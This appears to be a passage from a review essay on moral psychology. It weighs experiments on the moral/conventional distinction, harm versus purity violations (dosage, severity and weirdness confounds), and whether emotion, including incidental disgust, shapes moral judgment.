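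Nichols's account seems to imply that readers will side with the brother if they feel more disgust than sympathy, and with the sister if they feel more sympathy. Across three studies, how people assessed the downsides of each option predicted their verdicts better than their reactions to the situation or their general dispositions did. The design avoids comparing an upsetting story with a dull one, but it tests Nichols's account only indirectly. He was explaining which rules people regard as independent of authority, and someone could consider incest wrong in every country and still consider paralysis worse. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that he did not address dilemmas.

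Researchers have also given the standard task to people who respond less to others' distress. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested ten imprisoned psychopaths and ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The psychopaths responded the same way to moral and conventional violations, which many philosophers took as evidence that the distinction depends on feeling. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 prisoners in 2012, focusing on the question about authority, a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished the two kinds of violation. The later result deserves more weight because the sample was much larger. It suggests that a person can give the usual answers without the usual emotional reactions, although he may have learned those answers from people who have the reactions.

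### Harmful acts with permission

All these experiments rested on the assumption that people give the moral pattern of answers about clearly harmful acts. Kelly and colleagues questioned this. Almost all the harmful acts in earlier studies were schoolyard ones, even when the participants were murderers. So Kelly's team wrote stories about other harms, such as whipping, slavery and the abuse of military trainees, and recruited 1,635 adults online. Each participant read two versions of one story, said whether the act was OK in each, and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

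In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In one version, the law and the principal both forbid spanking, and in the other, neither does. Kelly's team used six sets of stories like this to test whether the wrongness of a harm depends on authority. These percentages of participants said that the act was OK:

| Act | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in military training | 9% | 58% |
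| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Kelly's team also varied time and place. Many participants thought whipping a drunken sailor was OK 300 years ago but not in 2004. Slightly more participants accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome (11%) than in the American South (7%), and the difference was statistically significant.

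Because the act is the same in both versions, neither its physical harm nor the kind of feeling it provokes can easily explain why permission changed so many answers. This is a problem for both Nichols and Turiel, who expect people to judge harmful acts wrong regardless of authority. The results are less damaging to a weaker version of the distinction, because in four of the six sets most people still condemned the act when it was permitted. Kelly's team also included no purely conventional acts, so they could not tell whether permission excuses a whipping less often than it excuses wearing pyjamas.

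The pattern in the table is roughly what the imaginary person with the badness scores would produce. Permission excused hitting and military abuse most often, and more people accepted these acts than the others even when they were forbidden, so they may have started closer to the threshold. Six acts are too few to give more than a hint. The pattern also fits the point Rosas (2012) makes in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that the contrast between adult and schoolyard violations does not explain the results, because two of the sets were schoolyard cases and gave similar results.

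Kelly's team tested Nichols's account directly with a story about people who eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals. They expected the story to provoke strong feelings, so on Nichols's account, people should have condemned the ritual everywhere. But 74% said it was OK in foreign cultures, and 56% said it was OK in Northern California. This is weaker evidence against the account than it looks, because the researchers assumed the strong feelings and did not measure them. The account also applies only to acts that people think a rule forbids, and more than half the participants saw nothing wrong with the ritual even in California. If the 26% who condemned it abroad were among the 44% who condemned it in California, then about six in ten of those who objected in California generalised their judgment.

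### The dispute over confounds

In 2012, Fraser defended the moral/conventional distinction by arguing that Kelly's pairs of stories differed in morally relevant ways. Quintelier and Fessler (2015) set out his argument and reply to it in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*. Fraser suggested that participants may accept a general principle that harming someone is permissible when it is necessary for a sufficiently valuable end. Three hundred years ago, whipping may have been the only punishment harsh enough to keep a lookout sober, and the crew's lives could depend on him, but on a modern ship it is probably unnecessary. The same principle could explain the answers about military training if people assume that the army knows which exercises soldiers need. Permission would then be evidence that the abuse is useful, and someone who changed their verdict between the two stories would be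 applying the same moral rule to different facts.

Quintelier, Fessler and a third colleague had already rewritten the whipping story to remove such differences. In their versions, the ship sails in international waters in 2010, with an American crew and a foreign flag, under a law that allows officers to punish sailors by whipping them or withholding food. In one version, officers always whip drunken sailors and never withhold food, and everyone on board thinks this appropriate. In the other, the custom is to withhold food instead. The officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes in both versions. Participants were significantly more likely to find the whipping permissible where it was the custom, and the effect was stronger when the story described more aspects of the custom. Participants' justifications for their answers showed no sign of Fraser's confound.

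This answers Fraser's specific objection, because both ships have a harsh punishment available and neither needs the whip more than the other. A defender of Turiel could still point to a difference in rights. A sailor who joins a ship where everyone accepts whipping knows what to expect and may have consented to it, while a sailor on the other ship is punished in a way nobody warned him about. Whipping may therefore wrong the second sailor more, even if it hurts both men equally.

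Quintelier and Fessler then argue that the classic studies are themselves confounded. To test whether people judge an act wrong regardless of convention, a researcher must ask them to imagine it in a place where it breaks no convention. The usual questions do this for conventional violations but not for moral ones. If nobody had a rule about saying grace before a snack, skipping it would break no convention. But in a standard example of a moral violation, a student drives his car through a crowded part of a campus, trying to hit people. Participants can imagine that many people do this and still assume that the victims object, the police forbid it, and there is a general consensus against it. They may therefore call the driving wrong because it still breaks a convention in the place they imagine.

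This confound is separate from emotion but affects the same items, because violent acts are both the most upsetting and the hardest to imagine as an accepted custom. The answers also depend on how well people handle hypothetical questions. In a 2014 experiment by Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Such an answer looks like a moral judgment by Turiel's criteria, but the respondent may simply not have taken the agreement into account.

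### Sorting violations by the answers they receive

The dispute over Kelly's results also raises a problem about how researchers decide which acts are moral violations. Suppose most people say that spanking is acceptable if the principal permits it. A defender of the distinction could respond that spanking is therefore conventional, or too complex to count. If researchers may reclassify or exclude acts because of the answers they receive, no result can refute the claim that moral violations receive the moral pattern of answers. Quintelier and Fessler call this circular and insist that researchers specify in advance which acts should produce which answers. They classify an act as moral if it involves harm, injustice or a violation of rights.

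Sorting acts by people's answers also lets emotion affect which acts are classed as moral. A researcher might test a hundred violations and put those that people call wrong everywhere into the moral set. If upsetting acts are more likely to get this answer, for whatever reason, the moral set will contain more upsetting acts than the conventional set. Moral violations will then provoke stronger emotion in a later experiment with the two sets, and the researcher may mistake this effect of the selection method for a discovery about morality.

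Even a definition fixed in advance leaves hard cases, because a convention can determine whether an act is harmful. Quintelier and Fessler give the example of speeding. Where the limit is 50 miles per hour, driving at 65 is dangerous and unfair to drivers who obey the limit. If the authorities raise the limit to 70 and put up signs, other drivers expect the higher speed and driving at 65 becomes acceptable. Quintelier and Fessler conclude that the wrongness of many harmful acts depends on convention. A follower of Turiel could reply that the rule against endangering people holds under both limits and only the danger has changed. To decide between these descriptions, a researcher would have to say beforehand whether the violation is "driving at 65" or "endangering others".

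### What remains after matching

The most direct test would match moral and conventional violations before asking Turiel's questions. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched them for seriousness in a 2002 conference paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes from a later quotation. When the conventional violations seemed as serious as the moral ones, children no longer distinguished the two by whether the wrongness depended on a rule or by the reasons they gave. They tended to judge the conventional behaviour as more obligatory. If this result is reliable, much of the classic difference comes from comparing serious acts with trivial ones, but a single conference paper is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

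A larger study points the same way, though less directly. In *Representations of moral violations*, Landy (2016) asked about 250 people in the United States to judge 25 violations from five moral domains, which he had matched for wrongness in pre-testing at about 5 on a scale from 1 to 9. For each act, participants imagined a foreign country where everyone had agreed that it was OK, and said whether it would be wrong for someone who grew up there. On average, they judged that only 2.34 of the five violations involving harm would be wrong. So when harmful acts are only moderately wrong, people often do not regard them as wrong everywhere. Landy included no conventional violations, so his study cannot show whether people would have judged even fewer of those to be wrong.

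Both studies matched violations for severity, not emotional intensity. The best evidence on feeling is still Nichols's study of disgusting table manners, such as spitting, which are upsetting but not standard moral violations. Judgments of seriousness and independence from authority did not distinguish these violations from hitting, so neither reliably shows that a violation is moral. Judgments of generality did distinguish them among college students, who thought hitting was wrong everywhere but did not think so of spitting, but not among children. People also gave different reasons, mentioning a victim for hitting and disgust for spitting. These reasons are a less independent sign than the others because the story about hitting supplies the victim.

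These experiments do not test a moral violation that hardly upsets anyone, such as taking a paper clip from a colleague's desk. If people say this is slightly wrong, but would be wrong in any office and even if the manager allowed it, they can recognise a moral rule without a strong feeling behind it. If they say the manager's permission excuses it as readily as it excuses wearing pyjamas, the usual answers about hitting probably depend more on its severity or the distress it causes than on the kind of rule it breaks.

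## Do harm and purity violations differ once severity and strangeness are matched?

Taking a colleague's paper clip breaks a moral rule but hardly upsets anyone. Acts such as eating a dead pet or sleeping with a sibling, by contrast, upset many people who cannot name a victim. Moral psychologists usually classify such acts as purity violations, and several have reported that people judge them by different principles than they apply to harmful acts. Critics reply that the experiments compared serious, familiar harms with mild, bizarre impurities, so the kind of rule may have nothing to do with the results.

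### Two explanations for the condemnation of impure acts

In Richard Shweder's research, Brahmins in India condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues point out in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that either harm or purity could explain this judgment. The participants thought the meal would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which would harm him, but they justified their judgment by talking about polluting the soul and defiling the body.

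Moral foundations theory treats pollution as a separate concern. On this theory, humans evolved an aversion that kept them from eating poisonous things and touching diseased corpses, and that later extended to symbolic threats such as sacrilege. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto, who helped develop the theory, set out a modest version of it on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They claim that evolution provides a "first draft" of the moral mind, which makes people likely to moralise five or more classes of concern, and that culture then revises the draft. They do not claim that the mind contains five sealed modules, each detecting one kind of violation. They also accept that judgments of harm are more common than the others, at least in Western cultures.

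The rival theory, dyadic morality, holds that perceived harm underlies all moral judgments. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) describes a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. The more closely an act matches the template, the more immoral it seems. Murder clearly matches it, but masturbation does so only for people who think it hurts someone. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, they explain that the harm may be to the self, the soul, the family or society. On their account, a conservative who believes that gay marriage leads to hell is worried about harm, even if a liberal researcher sees none.

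This broad definition makes the theory hard to test. Haidt and his co-authors complain that the definition covers almost any personal, group, institutional or spiritual offence, so some harm can always be found to explain a judgment. Asking people how harmful an act is doesn't help much either. Both sides agree that people tend to imagine a victim when none is obvious, so people may rate an act as harmful because they already condemn it.

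An experiment by Stanley (2019) gives some evidence that the thought of harm can make people condemn a taboo act more strongly. Participants judged taboo acts that had harmed nobody but could have. The more likely they thought harm had been, the more wrong they judged the act, and drawing their attention to harms that might have occurred made their judgments harsher. The experiment does not show that people would stop condemning the act if they were certain it carried no risk.

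A more decisive test is to make the same change to harmful and impure acts and see whether it affects judgments of both in the same way. If it does not, and the acts are otherwise comparable, people probably process the two kinds of violation differently.

### Severity and weirdness as confounds

Intention was the first change of this type to attract wide attention. *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity* (Boots, 2025) describes a 2011 experiment by Young and Saxe that included scenarios in which a person, either knowingly or by accident, served peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy or had consensual sex with a sibling. People judged the accidental poisoning much less harshly than the deliberate one, but they judged accidental incest almost as harshly as deliberate incest.

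An imbalance in severity could make intention seem to matter more for harm than for impurity. Suppose people judge any act half as wrong when it is accidental. A serious harm then drops from 6 points to 3, and a mild impurity from 3 to 1.5. Intention seems to matter twice as much for harm, although the same rule applied to both. Strangeness could also contribute, since serving the wrong food by accident is a familiar mistake, while accidental incest requires an elaborate story that readers may not believe.

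*Impure or Just Weird?* (Gray and Keeney, 2015), which Gray and Schein summarise in their SPSP post, investigated severity and weirdness as confounds in earlier research. The purity scenarios in that research, such as masturbating with a dead chicken, were weirder and less severe than standard harm scenarios such as murder. When more naturalistic scenarios controlled for these differences, the cognitive differences between harm and impurity disappeared.

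Naturalistic scenarios don't rely on bizarre acts chosen by researchers, but they may change what counts as purity. According to Boots, Gray and Keeney hold that "impure" is a synonym for "morally wrong". If people use the word that way, many everyday examples of impurity will also be harmful. Adultery, for instance, is common and many religions call it impure, but it also betrays a spouse.

The disappearance of a difference is also hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher crosses content (harm or purity) with severity and weirdness, and finds that harm and purity violations receive the same average judgment. Content could still matter in every combination, as these invented figures show. Each is the average judgment of purity violations minus the average judgment of harm violations:

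| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| **Weird** | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Ordinary** | −0.5 | +0.5 |

People judge harm and purity violations differently in each of the four combinations, but the differences average zero. A researcher therefore has to examine each combination as well as the overall average.

If a study uses only a few acts in each combination, one peculiar act could create or hide a difference, just as a few easy dilemmas created the slow approvals in Greene's experiment. A non-significant result also does not establish that two things are equal. To show that content makes no important difference, a researcher would have to specify in advance how large a difference would be important, then collect enough data, from enough different acts, to rule out a difference that large.

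Gray and Keeney's results do not show that harm and purity violations differ only in how upsetting they are, because controlling for severity does not hold emotional intensity constant.

Later experiments on intention mostly support the suspected confound. Harmful acts in this research often hurt someone else, while impure acts often affect only the person who does them. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reports that when a 2013 study varied and adjusted for the target of the act, the difference in the role of intention was notably smaller but still significant. Studies from 2017 and 2020 that varied or controlled for context, severity, weirdness and target found no significant difference. Most of the contrast between the peanuts and the incest may therefore come from properties other than the moral domain, though these null results don't prove that the domain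 has no effect.

### Is weirdness part of impurity?

Graham's *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment* is a comment on Gray and Keeney's paper, published in the same journal. Other researchers cite it for the point that atypicality is a feature of purity violations, since an act often seems impure because it seems unnatural. If this is right, matching impure acts with harmful ones for weirdness removes part of what makes them impure, and finding no difference afterwards would not show that people judge the two kinds of act alike.

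Gray and Keeney called their reply *Disconfirming Moral Foundations Theory on Its Own Terms*. In their SPSP post, Gray and Schein justify "on its own terms" by saying that their laboratory's studies used the scenarios, definitions and theory of moral foundations researchers. Haidt, Graham and Ditto answered that the tests were on Gray's terms, because a weak claim, that harm is central to morality, was tested against a version of moral foundations theory that nobody had defended, one with five sealed modules.

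Gray and Keeney are right that if the scenarios in the earlier experiments were confounded, those experiments are poor evidence for separate domains, however one defines purity. But the other side is also right that failing to find a difference with other scenarios cannot refute a theory that makes unnaturalness part of purity, especially if the theory never included the claim that people see no harm in impure acts.

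Schein and Gray would exclude bizarre acts from the debate. They compare a theory of moral judgment based on consensual incest and sex with chickens to a theory of mammals based on the platypus. This is a reasonable objection to treating such acts as typical of moral life, but a less convincing reason to ignore them, since a theory that claims to explain all moral judgment also has to explain judgments of unusual acts.

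An act can be weird without being unnatural or impure. Walking backwards to work is weird, but few people would call it impure. Researchers can therefore make harmful acts weirder without making them impure, and test whether people then judge them as they judge impure acts.

### How much, and how often

The experiment that first used this method, which Boots carried out, built on a study of quantity. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, asked whether doing something more often, or on a larger scale, makes it more wrong. They compared three predictions:

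- If people judge all violations in the same way, dosage should matter equally for harm and purity.
- If people attend to outcomes more when they attend to intentions less, dosage should matter more for purity.
- If any trace of impurity is enough for condemnation, as a single drop of a contaminant can seem to spoil a drink, dosage should matter less for purity.

Each act had a low-dosage and a high-dosage version, with the same quantities for harm and purity. One person starves a goat once or frequently, and another has intercourse with a goat once or frequently. One person punches one or 20 people, and another inappropriately touches one or 20 corpses. In the third experiment, Linda pushes a thumbtack a millimetre or a centimetre into a classmate's back, and Alice eats a piece of her neighbour's corpse that is a millimetre or a centimetre thick.

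Participants rated wrongness from 0 to 100. The increase from low to high dosage was smaller for purity in every experiment:

| Experiment | Participants | Increase for harm | Increase for purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| Second | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| Third | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

These results fit only the third prediction. Rottman and Young also answered one of Gray and Keeney's criticisms by matching the harms and impurities for severity in a pilot study. In the main experiments, the average wrongness of the two sets did not differ significantly, so a difference in baseline wrongness cannot easily explain why dosage affected them differently.

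The second experiment counts against the view that wrongness depends only on perceived harm. People rated the harm violations 68 out of 100 for harmfulness and the purity violations 55, but judged the two sets about equally wrong, so something other than harmfulness must have made up the difference. Still, 55 is well above zero, so Gray and his colleagues are right that people see harm in these supposedly harmless acts.

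The results also show how much the choice of acts can affect claims about the overlap between harm and purity. Gray and Schein cite a correlation of .87 between the two as a reason to doubt that they are distinct. In Rottman and Young's experiments, average harmfulness and average impurity were unrelated across the 16 acts in the second (r = .06) and moderately related across the 16 acts in the third (r = .45). Researchers who sample everyday wrongs and researchers who look for clear cases of each domain will probably reach different conclusions about whether impurity is distinct from harm.

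Rottman and Young considered whether emotional intensity could explain their results. People tend to pay less attention to quantity when they feel strong emotions, so if the purity violations were more disturbing than the harm violations, readers may have reacted to the act and ignored the amount. In an exploratory pilot study, however, harm and purity violations evoked similarly strong emotional reactions. This counts against the explanation, but a pilot is weak evidence for ruling out a confound.

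They regarded atypicality as part of purity, so they did not match the sets for weirdness. Readers who accept Gray and Keeney's criticism could therefore say that people ignored the number of corpses because touching even one is so bizarre.

### Harms with a microwave

Boots tested this explanation in a master's project at the University of Minnesota Duluth. He added a third kind of violation, bizarre harm, such as throwing a microwave at a cow or burning a person's arm with a Donald Duck magnifying glass. If weirdness makes people ignore dosage, they should ignore it in these cases too.

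A pilot study helped him to choose ten acts of each kind. People rated the weird harms about as harmful and as impure as the ordinary harms, and about as weird as the purity violations. In the main experiment, which he had preregistered, 314 people rated all 30 acts for wrongness, each in its low-dosage or high-dosage version. The final column gives the increase estimated by a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between acts:

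| Violation | Low dosage | High dosage | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | 68.5 | 80.2 | 11.1 |
| Weird harm | 72.7 | 81.9 | 7.9 |
| Purity | 73.4 | 75.3 | 0.7 |

People judged weird harms more harshly at high dosage, but the increase for purity violations was not significant. Boots concluded that weirdness is not why people are insensitive to dosage in purity violations, but his figures suggest it could be part of the reason. The effect of dosage was significantly smaller for weird harms than for ordinary ones, by 3.2 points, and it was 10.4 points smaller for purity violations than for ordinary harms. If weirdness reduces the effect of dosage equally for harm and purity, it would account for about three-tenths of the 10.4-point gap, and something else would have to explain the rest.

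A higher dosage may add less harm when the act is impure, since touching 20 corpses less clearly creates 20 victims than punching 20 people does. Dyadic morality could then explain the results without a separate purity mechanism, as long as perceived harm rose less with dosage for purity violations than for both ordinary and weird harms. Boots's pilot ratings allow a rough check. On a 7-point scale, ordinary harms were rated 0.96 points more harmful than purity violations at low dosage and 1.37 points more harmful at high dosage, which fits the explanation. But the gap between weird harms and purity violations was 1.23 points at low dosage and 1.10 at high dosage. Dosage therefore raised perceived harm no more for weird harms than for purity violations, yet it raised wrongness far more. Unless the upper limit of the harmfulness scale hid a further increase for weird harms, differences in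 perceived harm cannot explain this result.

Boots's comparison separates purity from weirdness better than it separates purity from emotional intensity. A burning may seem silly if it is done with a magnifying glass that has a cartoon duck on it, while cannibalism and incest are more likely to unsettle readers. If strong feelings make people ignore quantity, people would ignore it for incest and notice it for the burning, even though both acts are weird. Boots recognised that his weird harms could seem silly. He looked at individual acts and found no sign that the silly and unsettling ones produced different patterns, but he did not collect ratings of how each act made people feel.

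Both studies also used statistical models in which some acts could be worse than others but dosage had the same effect on every act of a given kind. If the effect varies a lot between acts, the true margin of error is larger than the published one, because each experiment included only eight or ten acts of each kind. Rottman and Young's third experiment partly eases this concern, since it used entirely new acts and still found a difference, though only about half as large as in the first.

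The gap does not establish a separate purity mechanism, even if weirdness fails to explain it, because harm and purity violations differ in other ways. Boots mentions that a punch might be self-defence, whereas it is hard to think of a good reason to fondle a corpse. Someone who punches 20 people is less likely to have an excuse than someone who punches one, so dosage may matter for harm partly because a higher dosage makes an excuse less likely. Dosage could matter in this way even to someone who applied a single moral principle to every act.

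### Is purity a single domain?

All these experiments treat purity violations as a group, which is misleading if they have little in common. Gray, DiMaggio and their co-authors found about nine meanings of purity in the research literature, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that psychologists have defined purity violations as those without obvious harm between people, and that such a category is bound to be a mixture. They see purity as a common theme in moral rhetoric, but find no good evidence that a distinct psychological mechanism underlies it.

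Kollareth, Brownell and colleagues (2022), in *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, tested whether mixing two kinds of purity violation matters. They divided 13 violations from earlier research into acts that threaten physical health, such as picking up dog faeces with bare hands, and acts that do not, such as signing away one's soul on a dare. They left out highly unusual acts and acts that combined both elements, such as thinking of scripture while defecating. Eighty Americans rated how each act made them feel and how moral or immoral it was.

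The health violations left people feeling disgusted and grossed out, but not very angry. The other violations provoked almost no emotion, least of all the feeling of being grossed out. Purity violations therefore vary widely in emotional intensity. A researcher who compares harm with purity could find purity more upsetting if the purity scenarios involve faeces, or less upsetting if they involve hymn books.

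Kollareth and his co-authors had participants rate immorality on a scale from 1 (extremely moral) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely immoral). Earlier scales often had no moral side, so a person who saw nothing wrong could choose only the lowest point, and any stray answer looked like condemnation. On the new scale, the health violations averaged 4.42 and the others 4.46, both between neutral and "barely immoral". The only act rated significantly worse than barely immoral was a man cooking and eating his dog after it died of natural causes.

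In a second study, violations that harmed other people averaged 6.72 on the same scale. In this study and two later ones, Kollareth's team found that people rated harmful acts as more disgusting than impure ones. In the later two, the team also asked about the soul, and people rated the harmful acts as more tainting as well. Yet disgust and a tainted soul are supposed to be marks of purity violations. In everyday speech, "disgusting" can express strong disapproval, so the higher disgust ratings do not mean that people find assault more physically revolting than vomit. For this reason, Kollareth and his co-authors also asked about feeling grossed out.

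These results help explain why severity and weirdness are hard to control together. Purity violations as severe as serious harms are often bizarre, and ordinary ones are often too mild. When Kollareth's team excluded highly unusual acts, they were left with purity violations that people hardly considered immoral. Rottman and Young found impure acts that matched their harmful acts in wrongness, but they had to use bestiality, incest and cannibalism. Boots did not try to fully cross domain and weirdness, because critics regard weirdness as an inherent part of purity violations.

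*Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism* (Graham, Atari and colleagues, 2023) continues to defend the concept of purity. The dosage experiments are the best support for that position here, because the difference between harm and purity remained when severity was matched, and most of it remained when the harmful acts were made weird. But purity is a mixed category, and those experiments used acts from its extreme end. If people are also insensitive to how often someone wears a dictator's old sweater or breaks a religious food rule, a common purity mechanism becomes more plausible. If they are insensitive only to the frequency of incest and cannibalism, the explanation may lie in those acts or the horror they provoke rather than in the rule against impurity.

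## Is emotion a confound or part of moral judgment?

Cannibalism may horrify people because it breaks a rule against impurity, so the horror and the rule need not be competing explanations for why people condemn it. Someone who regards the dead as sacred, for example, is horrified partly because eating them is a desecration. A researcher who removes the horror from a comparison therefore removes some of the rule's influence too. Whether to hold emotion constant depends on where it comes in the sequence from a broken rule to a verdict.

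### Three causal arrangements

| Role of emotion | Diagram | What holding emotion constant removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate feature | rule → verdict ← emotion | The influence of upsetting details unrelated to the rule | The effect of the rule |
| Mediator | rule → emotion → verdict, perhaps also rule → verdict | The part of the rule's effect that works through feeling | Only the part that bypasses feeling |
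| Consequence | rule → verdict → emotion | Part of the difference in verdicts | An underestimate of the rule's effect |

Emotion can be separate from the rule being tested. For example, a story about shoplifting might begin with the death of the shoplifter's dog, which makes the story sadder but has nothing to do with the rule against theft. If a researcher's stories about theft include details like this and the stories about queue-jumping don't, emotion is a confound in the ordinary sense. Matching the stories for sadness removes the confound, and any remaining difference in judgment is the one the researcher wanted to measure.

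If emotion is a mediator, whether to hold it constant depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the earlier calculation, moral violations were 3 points more intense than breaches of etiquette, and each point added 0.8 points of wrongness. If the broken rule caused the extra feeling, it raised wrongness by 2.4 points, all of it through feeling, so the effect falls to zero when feeling is held constant. Zero is the correct estimate of the rule's influence apart from feeling, but a researcher who wants to know whether people condemn an act more because it breaks a moral rule needs the full 2.4 points.

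If emotion is a consequence of the verdict, holding it constant gives a misleading answer to both questions. Suppose moral violations receive an average wrongness rating of 5.0 and breaches of etiquette 2.6, with a standard deviation of 1 within each set. Suppose also that the strength of people's feeling equals their wrongness rating plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A regression that adjusts for feeling will then estimate the rule's effect at 1.2 points instead of the true 2.4, although feeling influenced nobody's verdict. Matching items by hand creates a similar problem. To find a moral violation and a breach of etiquette that provoke equal feeling, the researcher has to pick a moral violation that people barely condemn or a breach that they condemn unusually strongly.

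### Felt emotion, described emotion and emotive wording

The arrangement also depends on which emotion the researcher means. In the sentence "A man took a woman's purse," changing "took" to "snatched" makes the wording more emotive. Adding that the woman sobbed on the pavement describes an emotion in the scenario. The reader's pity or anger is a felt emotion, which either change might or might not increase.

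Wording is the easiest of these to treat as a separate feature, because a writer can often change it without changing the act, as Schaich Borg and her colleagues tried to do with their colourful and plain versions. Even so, a word such as "snatched" can change the act by implying force. Described emotion is harder to separate from severity, since a sobbing victim has probably suffered more than a calm one. The offender's emotion may also reveal a motive. Glee, for example, suggests that he meant to hurt the victim. Felt emotion could fit any of the three arrangements. When researchers add emotion to a language model's prompt, they change the described emotion or the wording.

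A reader can also know that an act is disgusting without being disgusted. Piazza, Landy and colleagues propose in *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition* that people use this knowledge when they classify offences. Someone who is not easily disgusted may object to spitting at dinner because he knows it will disgust the other guests.

Another problem with measuring felt disgust is that people also use the word "disgust" to express disapproval, which is why Kollareth's team also asked about feeling grossed out. Piazza and his co-authors describe a 2002 study in which people recalled offences in response to different emotion words. "Disgust" brought to mind cheating and lying, much as "anger" did, whereas "grossed out" brought to mind blood and vomit. A researcher who controls for ratings of "disgust" may therefore be controlling for the moral judgment itself. *Bidirectional interplay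 of disgust and morality* (2025) still leaves open whether "moral disgust" is physical disgust or an artefact of language.

### Sentimentalists and their critics

Sentimentalists such as David Hume held that moral judgments rest on feeling. Haidt's social intuitionist model of 2001 is a psychological version of this view. On this model, someone who thinks about incest feels a flash of revulsion, judges at once that it is wrong, and looks for reasons afterwards. Emotion is therefore usually a mediator between the case and the judgment.

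The philosopher Jesse Prinz goes further, arguing that to believe an act is wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it (Avramova and Inbar, 2013, *Emotion and moral judgment*). On his view, the emotion conveys the concept "wrong", much as a mental image of a hue might convey the thought that cherries are red. If Prinz is right, none of the three diagrams fits, because they all show feeling and verdict as separate. Two scenarios that match in this sentiment would also match in moral judgment, so there would be no difference in judgment to measure. Nichols's account, on which a feeling has to back up a rule, is less extreme.

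Others think people make moral judgments by applying rules or assessing harm, and that feelings mostly follow. Kohlberg gave emotion a minor role. In 2009, Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser argued that the evidence did not establish that emotion mediates moral intuitions or forms part of moral concepts. One argument for this position, from Royzman and his colleagues, is that people regard some acts, such as tax evasion, as immoral without strong feeling. Another is that anger depends on what people believe about an act. In experiments by Russell and Giner-Sorolla, people were less angry when they learned an offender had acted unknowingly.

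A sentimentalist can reply that someone who calmly condemns tax evasion is still disposed to be angry about it, and would get angry if the evader were his rich neighbour. The experiments on anger also do not show that people judge an act wrong before they get angry. A participant might notice that a man acted on purpose, get angry, and only then judge that he acted wrongly. Critics can answer that people may be disposed to be angry at tax evaders because they believe tax evasion is wrong. And if a disposition counts even when no anger is felt, a calm participant who condemns an act is no longer evidence against the theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

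In an experiment by Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock, participants watched a video of a man beating up a teenager and then recommended punishments for unrelated offenders. The angrier the video made them, the harsher they were, but only if they believed that the attacker had escaped punishment. Anger apparently influenced later verdicts, as sentimentalists would expect, but its influence depended on a belief about justice, which gives their opponents some support too.

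According to Piazza and colleagues, researchers still have no reliable way to show that the emotion an act provokes comes before the judgment of that act. Researchers can instead produce a feeling by other means and see whether it changes the judgment.

### Disgust from an unrelated source

Psychologists call a feeling incidental if it has nothing to do with the scenario. When researchers randomly assign participants to a smell or film that produces such a feeling, neither the broken rule nor the verdict can be the reason one group feels worse than the other.

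Most of this research concerns disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that disgust suits this research because faeces and rotting corpses provoke it even when nobody has done wrong. Anger is usually a response to an offence, so it already contains something like a moral judgment.

In the earliest published experiment of this kind, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants judged offences such as bribery more harshly when the description contained their word. Some even condemned a student-council representative who chose topics that would stimulate discussion. Other researchers induced disgust by spraying a foul smell, seating participants at a filthy desk, or showing them the scene in the film *Trainspotting* in which an addict searches a toilet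 for his drugs.

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the disgusted group and the control group in standard deviations:

| Studies | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | .11 | .04 to .19 |
| 31 published | .17 | .07 to .27 |
| 19 unpublished | .03 | −.09 to .16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −.01 | −.12 to .10 |

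If wrongness ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, a *d* of .11 is about 2 points. The correction assumes that small studies give more scattered results than large ones, but that without publication bias those results would scatter evenly on both sides of the average. In the published research, too many of the small studies found large effects, so a procedure called trim-and-fill added ten hypothetical studies to restore the balance. Uneven scatter can have other causes, such as stronger disgust in the smaller studies, so the corrected figure is less certain than it looks in the table. The difference between published and unpublished studies was also only marginally significant (p = .09).

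Even .11 probably overestimates the effect of disgust, because many of the methods also gave participants something to disapprove of. Participants may have condemned the addict in the film, or resented an experimenter who sat them at a greasy desk. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat .11 as a plausible upper limit. A simple two-group experiment would need about 2,600 participants to detect an effect of that size with 80% power, but the studies Landy and Goodwin collected had about 100 on average.

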